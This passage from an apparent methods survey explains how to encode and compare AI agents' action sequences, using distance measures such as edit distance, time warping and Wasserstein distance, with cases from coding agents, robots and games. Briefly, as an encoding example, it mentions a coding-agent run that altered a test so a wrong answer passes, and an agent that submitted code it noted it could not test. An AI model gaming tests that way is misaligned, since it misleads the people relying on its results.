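The harness is a more serious confound. Oderinwale reports near-perfect accuracy for Agentless and Moatless, but each ran only one model, so the classifier could have recognized the harness instead of the model. If there were nine classes and the classifier correctly named all 900 runs from the three agents with their own harnesses, it would still have needed about 78% accuracy on the 1,739 SWE-agent runs to reach the reported overall accuracy. Chance is 17% for those runs, which came from six models. The models therefore probably differ within a single harness, though less than the overall accuracy suggests.

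A harness can determine the whole action sequence, as Agentless does. It follows a script that locates the fault, patches it and validates the patch. Every run took 13 steps, and the induced vocabulary reduced the whole run to a single item. In SWE-agent the same model, Claude 3.5, averaged 33 steps and had a repertoire of 42 items. Agentless solved 41% of its tasks, but its solved and unsolved runs have the same sequence because, at this level, the sequence describes only the script. To compare two models inside such a harness, an investigator would need a finer encoding that includes, for example, which file the model chose to patch.

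### Labels from a language model

The A-B-D study used the Act-ONOMY taxonomy, which Gao, Sun and colleagues built from 565 descriptions in research papers (*How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, 2026). It has 10 actions, such as planning, evaluating and executing, which divide into 46 sub-actions and then into 120 "leaf" categories. A language model reads each turn of a run, picks out passages from the agent's written thoughts and its actions, and labels each passage at all three levels.

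These labels can capture information that action types miss. In one failed repair of Django, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it could not run a Django server, and submitted anyway. An action type would record only "submit", while the taxonomy has separate leaves for planning a check, recognising a limit and ending the run. In a set of 32 runs, the agent recognised a limit and then submitted in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes, which is too few to establish a link with failure. The labels also depend on what the agent writes, so an agent that submitted untested code without comment would get different labels for the same action.

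Gao and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with kappa.

| Level | Three language models, 523 passages | People, 90 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 120 leaves | 0.65 | 0.27 |

People agreed well on the broad actions but poorly on the leaves, the finest labels. The models still agreed with each other on the leaves, but in a separate comparison on 36 passages, their agreement with a person was only about 0.3. The models may therefore share conventions that people don't. The figures for the models also cover only passages that all three chose to label, so they don't reflect disagreement about which passages deserved a label. In the A-B-D study, agreement between a model and a person was only 0.30, so the labelling setup probably matters too. For now, the ten broad actions look usable, but the leaves are better treated as suggestions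 for what to read.

Oderinwale was much more pessimistic about language models as labellers. Four models had average kappas between 0.12 and 0.16, and Oderinwale describes agreement between model families as near zero. Each model received a bug report, the correct patch and an engineer's response. It graded the response on four scales, found the first step of the plan that departed from the patch, and classified the departure as "surface", "compositional", "relational" or "none". This requires understanding the bug and judging a whole plan, whereas an Act-ONOMY labeller only names the action in a short passage, with a codebook and a library of difficult cases to consult. The studies also used different models. Oderinwale's included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, while Gao and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Neither study's level of agreement can therefore be assumed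 to hold for the other's task.

A language model may also give the same technique different names in separate passes, so *Skill Transfer* (2026) has it label a strong agent's run and a weak agent's run together. This makes labels more consistent within a pair, but labels from different pairs may still not match. Because a change of model or prompt could alter such labels, Shu and colleagues use them only for exploratory analysis and base their main claims on fixed rules.

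### Clustering steps into numbered states

An investigator can also derive the categories from the text of the steps. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, did this for agents in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. An embedding model turned each action, and each reply from the environment, into a vector of 3,072 numbers, with similar texts getting similar vectors. The researchers joined the two vectors for each step and pooled the steps from up to 50 runs of one task. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then found dense groups of at least five steps, without the number of groups being set in advance. Each group became a numbered state, and steps outside every group shared one extra state. A run of four steps might then be written as 3, 3, 7, 1. Numbered states also suit methods that need discrete symbols, such as the sequence graph transform.

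Gill and colleagues used the states to predict success, which worked fairly well. The order of the states mattered surprisingly little. In eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, adding information about order improved a classifier's score by less than 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Comparing agents would take some changes. State numbers are meaningful only within one clustering, so the investigator has to pool both agents' steps before clustering them. Even then, state 7 in one task is unrelated to state 7 in another. The states also include the environment's replies, so two agents can take the same action and land in different states. Clustering the actions alone avoids this. Differences in wording may also affect the clusters. For the medical benchmark, the researchers stripped conversational padding from the agent's questions so that the vectors would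 reflect what it asked. Without a similar step, a comparison of two agents might mostly detect differences in phrasing, such as how polite each one is.

### Checking that the encoding did not create the result

Labelling errors distort a comparison most when they affect one agent more than another. Suppose two agents each spend 20% of their steps on testing. One always uses a standard test command, which the parser recognises, while the other runs half its tests through its own scripts, which the parser labels "other". The encoded data will show 20% testing for the first agent and 10% for the second, and recording more runs won't correct the difference. An overall accuracy figure can't rule out this problem. To check for it, a person who doesn't know which agent is which should relabel a random sample of each agent's actions, so that the investigator can compare error rates by agent and type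 of action.

The investigator should then repeat the comparison at neighbouring levels of detail: with and without the file's role, with repeated actions kept and merged, or with 128 and 256 vocabulary items as well as 192. Gill and colleagues did a similar check after encoding runs from different models differently. They treated each function call as a step for two models, but grouped all the calls made at once into a single step for a third. On a subset of tasks, the two methods gave prediction scores within 0.01 of each other, so the choice hardly affected their result.

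The level at which actions are compared sometimes changes the result. Shu and colleagues compared failed runs with successful runs of the same task, first by the files the agents worked in and then by the functions. Between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 in the same harness, 79% of failed runs departed from the successful run in their choice of files, but only 19% in their choice of functions. Between Claude Code and OpenCode with the same model, the figures were 38% for files and 52% for functions. The function figures cover only cases in which the researchers could identify the function, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a good summary of either result would distinguish files from functions. For GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, the runs often covered different files but usually reached the same functions.

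## Measuring the distance between two action sequences

Encoding the actions turns each run into a string of symbols, and the investigator then needs a number for how far apart two strings are. The common measures differ mainly in which changes they ignore. The three grid routes make a good test because most people would group A (RDRDRDRD) and B (DRDRDRDR) as zigzags and separate them from C (RRRRDDDD).

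| Measure | What it ignores | Time for length *n* | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action counts | all order | *n* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hamming | nothing | *n* | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Levenshtein | nothing, but shifts cost little | *n*² | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Time warping | repeats of a matched action | *n*² | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Compression | mostly, where shared passages occur | about *n* | too short | too short | too short |

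Hamming distance makes C the nearer neighbour of A, while Levenshtein distance and time warping make it B.

### Counts and positions

The simplest measure counts how often each action occurs in each run and adds up the differences. Every successful route has four R and four D, so the distance between any two of the 70 routes is zero. Counts are still enough to tell, for example, which agent tests more often. Counting pairs of neighbouring actions captures some of the order. Route A contains RD four times and DR three times, B contains RD three times and DR four times, and C contains RD once, RR three times and DD three times. Adding up the differences in pair counts gives a distance of 2 between A and B and 12 between A and C.

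Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. B makes the same moves as A but shifted by one step, so the two differ at all eight positions. Hamming distance suits runs in which each position has a fixed role, as in a harness that always locates, patches and validates in that order. In other runs, one extra action near the start can misalign every later step.

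This problem affects Yagubyan's finding that repeated runs were more alike in the order of their tool calls than in the arguments. Yagubyan measured the order with Levenshtein distance, which allows for shifts, but compared arguments at the same step number and generally scored a step as 0 if the tools differed. One extra call could therefore lower the score for all later arguments, so part of the gap may come from how the steps were matched.

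### Levenshtein distance

Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* symbols of *x* and the first *j* symbols of *y*. Then *L*(*i*, 0) = *i*, *L*(0, *j*) = *j*, and otherwise

*L*(*i*, *j*) = min { *s*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) + *L*(*i*−1, *j*−1), 1 + *L*(*i*−1, *j*), 1 + *L*(*i*, *j*−1) }

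The three options pair the two current symbols, delete a symbol, or insert one. The cost *s* is 0 if those symbols match and 1 if they don't. For RD and DR, the recurrence fills this table, and the answer is in the bottom right corner:

| | start | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **R** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Turning A into B also takes two edits, deleting the first R and adding an R at the end. Turning A into C takes four substitutions, because no shift aligns them in fewer edits.

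The table has about as many cells as the product of the two lengths, which is 1,332 for the two Django runs of 37 and 36 actions and 400 million for two games of 20,000 frames. Nobody knows an exact algorithm that takes substantially less than quadratic time on all inputs. The usual explanation assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, but *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) derives the same barrier for deterministic algorithms from a newer hypothesis. Similar runs are much faster to compare, since strings of total length *N* at distance *k* take time proportional to about *N* + *k*² (Gorbachev, 2026, *Edit Distance Approximation*). An algorithm that OpenAI released in October 2026 approximates the distance to within any chosen percentage in nearly linear time.

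Levenshtein distance can compare runs of unequal length, but it is never smaller than the difference in length, and its maximum grows with the length of the runs. Yagubyan and *CostBench* (2025), a benchmark of planning by tool-using agents, therefore divide it by the length of the longer run. The result can be misleadingly small if the runs contain idle time. A and C are 4/8 = 0.5 apart. If both agents then waited for 92 steps, the distance would fall to 4/100 = 0.04, although their routes had not changed.

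The investigator can also change the weight of each edit, which can reverse the ranking. With insertions and deletions weighted 1 and substitutions 0.4, A is still 2 from B but only 1.6 from C. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, assigns a weight of 1 to a different tool and 0.5 to the same tool with different arguments. If an agent calls the right first tool with a wrong argument, adds an unnecessary call and then finishes correctly, its sequence is 1.5 from the reference.

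Weighting all insertions, deletions and substitutions equally can give too little weight to the one step that matters. In the date-parsing example, run 3 changed the test to accept a wrong answer. If the encoding separates source edits from test edits, run 3 is one substitution away from run 1, while a run that repaired the function properly but read two more files would be two insertions away. Raising the weight of that substitution above 2 has no further effect, because deleting the source edit and inserting the test edit gives a distance of 2. To increase the distance further, the investigator also has to give more weight to inserting or deleting a test edit.

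Levenshtein distance also penalises changes of order that make no difference to the task. An agent that reads file 1 and then file 2 is two edits from an agent that reads them in reverse order. *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of mapping and spatial analysis, points out that many equally valid trajectories may differ only in the order of independent steps or in the choice between interchangeable operations. A large distance from a single reference run is therefore weak evidence of a different strategy. One remedy is to put independent steps into a standard order before comparing, and another is to collect several valid references and use the nearest.

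### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping comes from speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. It aligns two sequences in order, but lets one symbol match several consecutive symbols in the other sequence. With *c*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) as the cost of matching two symbols, the recurrence is

*W*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) + min { *W*(*i*−1, *j*), *W*(*i*, *j*−1), *W*(*i*−1, *j*−1) }

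The table starts with *W*(0, 0) = 0 and every other cell in row 0 and column 0 set to infinity. Unlike Levenshtein distance, warping adds no fixed penalty for stretching a sequence, so only mismatches increase the distance.

In the grid distances, each pair of aligned actions adds 0 if the actions are the same and 1 if they differ. A and B are 2 apart because their first moves have to be paired with each other, as do their last moves, and both pairs differ. For A and C, the alignment with the smallest total pairs all four of C's Rs with A's first R. The rest of A, which includes three Rs, then has to be paired with C's Ds, so the distance is 3.

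Warping removes differences in how long an action lasts. The sequences "search, wait, edit" and "search, wait, wait, wait, edit" have a distance of 0, which is useful if the extra waits come from a slow server. Warping does not remove waits that only one agent has, so "search, edit" has a distance of 3 from the second sequence. It can also hide a real habit, such as the long series of file reads that distinguished Claude 4 from other coding agents.

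Because the matching cost can be any numerical difference, warping also works for continuous movements. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, used it to compare people with agents controlling a simulated hand in four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen and moving a ball. They trained some agents with standard algorithms and others that could only choose among short movements learned from human demonstrations. They rescaled the warping distance so that 1 means an agent's runs are as close to human runs as human runs are to each other, and 0 means they are no closer than a random agent's.

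On the door task, an agent trained with the standard algorithm RLPD succeeded in 96% of attempts but scored only 0.28 for its actions. The version restricted to human movements succeeded in 93% and scored 0.91. People also noticed the difference in how the two agents moved. Nineteen evaluators watched pairs of videos, one of a human and one of an agent, and tried to pick the human. Across the four tasks, they mistook the restricted agent for the human 39% of the time, compared with 24% for the standard one. Several complained that the standard agent did not grip the door handle properly.

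Warping scores and people's judgments agreed less well among the unrestricted agents. Of these four, the agent trained with the algorithm IQL had the best average warping score for actions (0.52), but it fooled people least often (13%). A high score also doesn't imply competence, since one restricted agent scored 0.91 in the hammer task and never succeeded. There were also few reference runs, because the researchers kept only a tenth of each task's 25 demonstrations for testing.

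### When distances break the triangle inequality

A distance satisfies the triangle inequality if going from *x* to *z* directly is never longer than going through a third sequence *y*. Ordinary Levenshtein distance satisfies it, but time warping may not:

- RDDDR to RDR costs 0, because the three Ds all match one D.
- RDR to RR costs 1, because one D has to match an R.
- RDDDR to RR costs 3, because three Ds have to match an R.

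The direct distance is 3, while the distances along the detour add up to 1. Two sequences with a warping distance of zero are therefore at different distances from a third. This can cause errors in clustering methods that assume the triangle inequality and in search methods that use it to skip comparisons.

Dividing Levenshtein distance by the longer length can also violate the triangle inequality. RD and RDR are 1/3 apart, as are RDR and DR, but RD and DR are 2/2 = 1 apart, which is more than 1/3 + 1/3. Custom edit costs do not cause this problem if they are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, with insertions and deletions included, as Gorbachev notes. AgentLTL's costs meet these conditions.

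Another solution is a method that does not need the inequality. In *The Induced Matching Distance*, Perera-Lago, Torras-Casas and colleagues (2025) simulated ten robots passing each other in a corridor. They measured warping distances between the robots' movements over about five seconds and tracked how groups of similar movements changed over time. A classifier using this signal correctly identified which of three navigation algorithms the robots were using in 97.5% of test simulations.

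### Compression distance

A file compressor shortens a file by finding repeated patterns. If one sequence shares patterns with another, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi (2004), in *Clustering by Compression*, turned this into a general measure, the normalised compression distance:

NCD(*x*, *y*) = ( *C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)} ) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}

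Here *C* is the compressed length and *xy* is the two sequences joined. Suppose *x* compresses to 100 bytes and *y* to 120. If the joined file takes 130 bytes, the distance is (130 − 100)/120 = 0.25. If it takes 220, neither sequence helped to compress the other, and the distance is 1.

The measure needs no list of important features, and it can detect a shared routine even if one agent uses it early and the other late, in which case Levenshtein distance would be large. But a compressor needs enough material to find patterns. For eight-letter routes, the result would mostly reflect the compressor's fixed overhead. On much longer zigzags, the distance between A and B would be small, since both repeat the same two moves. The result also depends on which compressor is used, and it includes no alignment to show which steps differ. The measure is most useful for a first look at long runs, when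 the investigator doesn't yet know what to look for.

### Origins in evolutionary robotics

Many of these ideas entered the study of agents through evolutionary computation, in which researchers repeatedly select and mutate the best controllers. A population can get stuck when all its members settle on the same mediocre behaviour. Rewarding members for being different helps, but differences between their genomes or networks are a poor guide to how differently they act.

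*Sustaining diversity using behavioral information distance* (Gomez, 2009) therefore applied compression distance directly to trajectories. It tested the measure on the Tartarus problem, in which an agent pushes blocks to the walls of a small grid and can see only the neighbouring squares. Compression distance produced fitter and more general solutions than four other measures.

Doncieux and Mouret compared several general-purpose measures in *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* (2010). They evolved controllers for a simulated robot that collected balls and put them in a basket, selecting for both the number of balls and behaviour that differed from the rest of the population. The measures used only the robot's sensor and motor values, yet classified behaviours broadly as people did. The measures closest to human judgement were not clearly the ones that worked best in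 evolution, so a distance that suits one purpose may be a poor choice for another.

*Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (Jackson and Daley, 2019) used Levenshtein distance to compare agents that played four Atari games. Jackson and Daley wrote each game as a string of up to 20,000 actions and filled any frames after the agent's death with x. To reduce the computation 40-fold, they cut the strings into segments of 500 actions and added up the distances between corresponding segments. However, a shift can then add two edits in every segment. On the grid, cutting the routes in half makes A equally far from B and C, at 4 each. Cutting them into pairs of actions gives distances of 8 and 4, the same as Hamming distance.

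In their first experiment, Jackson and Daley selected agents almost entirely for how far their actions were from those of earlier agents. A baseline that selected for game score scored significantly higher in three of the four games. But the agents selected for novelty survived longer in two games, averaging 5,242 frames in Assault against 3,538 for the baseline. The padding may have contributed, because an agent that outlives the others automatically has a different string. To test this, they selected for survival time alone in Ms. Pac-Man. Average scores diverged from those under Levenshtein distance after 160 generations, so the two criteria are not equivalent, although survival may still have had some influence.

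The second experiment selected agents by score and used distance only when progress stalled, to restart from the stored agents whose actions differed most from those of the current population. This method beat the baseline in two games and made no significant difference in the other two. In Ms. Pac-Man, it also beat restarting from randomly chosen stored agents, by 3,790 points to 3,377, which is the most direct evidence that the distance itself helped. However, the significance tests compared 30 games per method rather than repeated training runs, so luck in training could also explain the gap.

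### When a simpler measure is enough

Distance measures can be tested on simulations where the right answer is known. In *More sophisticated is not always better*, Jäger and Wolf (2025) simulated pulling a small molecule out of a protein in known directions, then checked whether four distance measures could recover those directions.

Euclidean distance compares two trajectories step by step, much as Hamming distance does for symbols. On 235 trajectories, it took 24 seconds, while time warping took 26 minutes. Wasserstein distance, which compares the distribution of values and ignores their order, took about two minutes. Procrustes analysis, which rotates and rescales one trajectory to fit the other, took 11 hours. When the directions were well separated, all four measures could recover them almost perfectly. When two directions overlapped, time warping produced the worst groupings, and either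 Euclidean or Wasserstein distance produced the best, depending on how the molecule was pulled.

The molecule was pulled at a steady speed in all these simulations, so there was little difference in timing for warping to correct. Jäger and Wolf note that warping may do better where timing varies strongly, as it does with coding agents, where one may take several times as many actions as another on the same task. The result is still a good reason to start with a measure that takes little computation. Investigators can also copy the design by collecting runs whose strategies they already know and checking which measure groups them correctly.

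## Measuring the distance between two agents

An agent's runs vary, so a distance between two agents has to compare probability distributions over trajectories, not single runs. In the earlier example, an agent crosses the grid by route A (RDRDRDRD) in 90% of its runs and by route C (RRRRDDDD) in the other 10%. A second agent has the reverse proportions. A single run from each would show the same route 18% of the time, which is also how often two runs of the same agent would show different routes.

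A distance between two agents should be zero when their distributions are the same. Averaging the distances between many of their runs doesn't meet this requirement. A and C are a Levenshtein distance of 4 apart, so two identical agents that each chose A and C equally often would have an average distance of 2.

### Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distances

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions *p* and *q* give to each outcome. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

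H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

JSD(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½H(*p*) − ½H(*q*)

The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no outcome in common. If the two agents are equally likely beforehand, it is the average information that one outcome gives about which agent produced it. For the two agents above, the average of the distributions has an entropy of 1 bit and each agent's distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits.

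The better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), is infinite whenever an outcome is possible under *p* but impossible under *q*. This happens often with trained agents, because many of them always take the same action in a given situation.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how different the outcomes are. It is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving some probability costs the amount moved times the distance it travels:

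W₁(*p*, *q*) = min Σ *m*(*x*, *y*) *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* is the distance between two outcomes, *m*(*x*, *y*) is the probability moved from *x* to *y*, and the minimum is over all plans that turn *p* into *q*. In the example, the optimal plan moves 0.8 of the probability from A to C, which are 4 edits apart, so the distance is 3.2 edits. A common variant, W₂, squares the distances before averaging and takes the square root of the result.

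Suppose three drivers take the same bend, one always steering at 10 degrees, one at 11 and one at 40. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 bit for every pair, because it ignores how far apart the angles are. The Wasserstein distance is 1 degree between the first two drivers and 30 between the first and third. *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning* (2018) makes the same point about whole trajectories: the Wasserstein distance takes their geometry into account, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For actions with no natural order, such as reading, editing and testing, the investigator has to supply the distances. If every pair of different actions is 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance is the total probability that has to move to turn one agent's distribution into the other's.

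### Comparing actions in the same states

One way to compare agents is to put them in the same state, measure the divergence between their action probabilities, and average over states. Routes A and B (DRDRDRDR) both pass through the start and the next three squares on the diagonal. They leave each of these four squares in different directions, so the average Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 bit. Routes A and C share three squares in which the agent has to move, and leave only one of them, the square to the right of the start, in different directions, so their average divergence is 1/3 bit.

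Two agents may share few states. B and C share only the start, where they differ, so their divergence is also 1 bit, but it is based on a single decision. An investigator could instead count all 16 decisions in the two runs and treat the agents as agreeing wherever only one of them went. The share of decisions in disagreement would then be 1/2 for A and B, 1/8 for A and C, and 1/8 for B and C. B and C would change from as far apart as possible to quite close, only because of an assumption about what each would do in squares it never visited.

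#### Playstyle distance

In a video game, two players almost never see exactly the same screen. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, addressed this with a measure called playstyle distance, which needs only recorded screens and actions. It has four steps:

1. A neural network compresses each screen into one of about a million codes. Training rewards it for codes from which it can reconstruct the screen and predict the player's action.
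2. The method keeps the codes that occur at least twice in both players' recordings.
3. For each of these shared states, it computes the W₂ distance between the two players' action frequencies.
4. It averages these distances, weighting states once by the first player's visits and once by the second's, and takes the mean of the two averages.

If the players share no states, the distance is undefined.

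Lin and colleagues tested whether the measure could identify players, rather than strategies, by matching new recordings to the nearest known player. In a racing game with 25 computer drivers, which differed in target speed and in how much random noise affected their steering and acceleration, it picked the right driver 70% of the time, against 4% by chance. With raw screens as states, it did no better than chance, because no two drivers had any screens in common. On seven Atari games, each with 20 trained agents, accuracy ranged from 80% to 99%, against 5% by chance.

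In his later dissertation, Lin reports that weighting shared states by visits identified drivers' speeds with 91% accuracy, compared with 76% when every shared state counted equally. The choice of distance between action frequencies mattered more. For six people who each used a car's booster in their own way, accuracy was 95% with W₁, 93% with W₂, 77% with a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence and 37% with the ordinary version. Small samples probably explain much of the difference, since an action missing from one player's recordings can make the Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite. The comparison did not include the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite in such cases.

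The size of the states also matters, because players share no states if they are too fine, and each state mixes different situations if they are too coarse. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2024) measured this trade-off on the 25 drivers. Treating the whole game as one state, which reduces the comparison to overall action frequencies, gave 35% accuracy. The million-code version gave 73%, and a much finer one gave 4%, no better than chance. Combining all three gave 77%. But in Ms. Pac-Man, overall action frequencies alone were enough to identify every agent.

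Some states are visited by only one of the players. A small overlap may mean that the players have different styles, but it may also come from randomness in the game or from other players' decisions. In the same work, Lin and colleagues proposed a similarity score in which each shared state counts for more the more alike the actions are, each unshared state counts as zero, and the total is divided by the number of states that either player visited. On the grid, this lowers the similarity of A and C slightly, since they share 3 of 13 squares while A and B share 4 of 12. A is still closer to C than to B, because A and C make the same move in two of their shared squares.

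#### System Neural Diversity

If the investigator can query the policies, there is no need to wait until both agents reach the same state. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, did this for teams of simulated robots. They recorded the team's runs, gave every recorded observation to every robot's policy, and compared the resulting action distributions:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = average over recorded observations *o* of W₂(π*ᵢ*(· | *o*), π*ⱼ*(· | *o*))

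System Neural Diversity is the average of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of robots in the team. Comparing two agents requires only *d*(*i*, *j*).

The robots' actions were velocities drawn from normal distributions, for which W₂ has an exact formula. If two such distributions have means 1 apart and the same standard deviation, W₂ is 1 whatever that standard deviation is. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 1 and 50 when it is 0.1, even though the average velocities are the same in both cases. Since training often reduces the standard deviation of a policy's actions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence could grow even if the average actions stayed the same.

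In one experiment, four robots had to reach assigned goals. The researchers gave them four different goals, then three, two and one. The teams all reached the same reward, but their diversity fell as more robots shared a goal, and was close to zero when all four did.

A distance of zero doesn't always mean that two robots do the same thing. In another task, two robots joined by a bar with an off-centre load had to pass through a narrow gap. A team with one shared policy and a team with two separate policies both reached the maximum reward. The distance between robots that share a policy is zero by definition, yet these robots could still take different roles because their observations indicated which robot the policy was controlling. When Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations, the team with separate policies kept more of its reward.

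#### Recorded runs or access to the policy

Playstyle distance works for people and closed systems, but it needs enough recorded visits to each state to estimate the action frequencies. Querying a policy can give its exact action probabilities, and the investigator can choose the states. But one of the agents may never reach some of those states in its own play, and its behaviour there may be arbitrary. Bettini and colleagues reduced this risk by using only observations from real runs of the team, not random observations.

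A language model behind a paid interface falls in between. An investigator can often replay the first steps of one agent's run to another agent and ask for the next action. But if the interface doesn't return probabilities, estimating them takes many calls per state. The second agent would also be continuing a history it might never have produced itself.

### Comparing the states that agents visit

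Another family of measures compares where the agents go. For each state, the investigator computes the share of an agent's steps spent there, and then measures the divergence between the two sets of shares. In theoretical work, this is the occupancy measure, which usually gives later steps less weight. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, defines it for pairs of states and actions as

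ρ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(*S*ₜ = *s*, *A*ₜ = *a*)

where *t* is the step, P is the probability that the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a* at that step, and γ is a number below 1. If an agent's choices depend only on the current state, these frequencies determine its policy in every state it reaches.

Recorded runs are enough for this comparison if they include the states, or if the investigator can work out the states from the actions, as on the grid. Each route visits eight squares before the end, so each of those squares accounts for 1/8 of the visits. A and B share four squares, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.5 bits. A and C share three, so their divergence is 0.625 bits.

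Visit shares lose the order of events. Suppose one agent flips a coin at the start and then follows either A or B to the end, while another flips a new coin at each of the four diagonal squares. They visit every square equally often, and in each shared square they make each move with the same probability, so both families of measures give a distance of zero. But the first agent takes only two routes, while the second can take any of 16. The first agent has to remember its coin flip. Language-model agents have this kind of memory because their earlier steps normally stay in the text they read. For agents with memory, the state has to include the relevant history, or the investigator has to compare whole trajectories.

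### Counting how far apart the states are

Comparing visit shares also ignores how far apart states are. C shares only its starting square with B, and only that square with the route along the left and bottom edges (DDDDRRRR). Both pairs have a divergence of 0.875 bits, although B stays much closer to C than the edge route does.

A third family of measures therefore includes the distance between states. On the grid, a natural choice is the city-block distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two squares. Compared at the same times, A and B are alternately 0 and 2 steps apart, an average of 1.0 over the eight squares. A and C are 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 2, 2 and 0 steps apart, an average of 1.5. C and the route along the opposite edges are 4.0 steps apart on average.

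| Measure | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in shared squares, in bits | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Shares of visits, in bits | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Mean city-block distance at equal times | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

By its actions, A is nearer to C. By its positions, it is nearer to B.

Comparing positions at equal times works poorly when one agent is slower. Time warping can correct for this, or the investigator can ignore time and use the Wasserstein distance between the shares of visits. On the grid, the Wasserstein distances are also 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5, because no other way of pairing the squares lowers the total.

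*How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) relates the Wasserstein distance between two agents' occupancy measures to the difference in their rewards. If a small change in state or action can change the reward only slightly, agents that are close together must earn similar rewards. But agents can also earn the same reward while being far apart, as the three grid routes do.

### The idle footballer

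Fu and colleagues argue that measures of diversity should include the distance between states. Their grid example has two routes near the diagonal and a third along the boundary, much like A, B and C. They assume people would see the two diagonal routes as the most similar pair, and compare several measures with this judgement.

| Measure | Two diagonal routes | Diagonal and boundary |
|---|---|---|
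| Kullback-Leibler divergence between actions | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between whole trajectories | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Share of decisions that differ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Straight-line distance between lists of actions | 2.6 | 1 |
| Straight-line distance between lists of positions | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Wasserstein distance between positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Only the two measures based on positions agree with the human judgement. The first two can't distinguish the pairs, and the next two rank them in the opposite order.

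In their second example, the random actions of an idle football player far from the ball can register as a large change, although the team attacks exactly as before. This is especially a problem when a training method rewards diversity, because the easiest way to earn the reward may be to vary actions that have no effect.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Fu and colleagues compared diversity rewards by training sets of four football policies and counting the distinct passing routes. With three controlled attackers, a reward based on state distance produced an average of 3.0 routes, and one based on actions produced 2.7. For corner kicks, with all eleven players controlled, the averages were 3.0 and 1.7. Adding actions to another version of the state-based measure made no difference with three attackers, but reduced the average for corners from 2.7 to 1.0. The larger differences for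 corners fit the explanation that more players provide more irrelevant actions to vary, though each average covers only three training runs. The experiment also tested which reward produces more varied football, which is only indirect evidence of how well each measure compares two finished agents.

### When state distance misses the point

State distance requires a sensible way to measure how far apart two states are, which is easy on a grid but harder in football. Fu and colleagues first scored the diversity of a set of policies by how far apart the visited states were. A set of four policies that used four distinct passing routes scored 0.0378, while another set that kept passing to the same player scored higher, at 0.0397. A short pass between neighbouring players hardly changes the positions on the pitch, while shooting from a different place changes them a lot. Fu and colleagues therefore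 switched to counting passing routes, a feature designed specifically for football.

Irrelevant information in the state may be less of a problem. When the researchers added random numbers to the state, or used the game's full 115-number description, their training method still found three distinct strategies on average. It used a version of the Wasserstein distance in which a neural network learns which differences between states matter. The researchers don't claim that state distance works for every problem, and they note that their method assumes the state is described in terms of objects such as players and the ball.

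The problem is clearer with coding agents. Running the tests may leave the repository unchanged, so an agent that tests its fix before submitting can pass through the same versions of the code as one that doesn't. In the date-parsing example, the run that changed the test altered about as many lines as the runs that repaired the function. Counting changed lines would miss both differences, while comparing action types would reveal them if source edits and test edits were counted separately. The investigator could add facts such as "the agent has tested this version" to the state, but would first have to know that they matter.

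When it isn't clear in advance which differences matter, it makes sense to compute both kinds of distance. A large difference in actions with a small difference in states may come from irrelevant actions, like those of the idle footballer, or from an important choice that the state doesn't record. The investigator can find out which by looking at the decisions that contribute most to the difference in actions.

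### A distilled model and its teacher

Oderinwale also compared the ten coding agents by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The smallest divergence, 0.25 bits, was between Claude 3.7 and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model distilled from Claude 3.7 by training on its runs. Models from different generations of the same family were 0.518 bits apart, and the same model in two harnesses was 0.533 bits apart.

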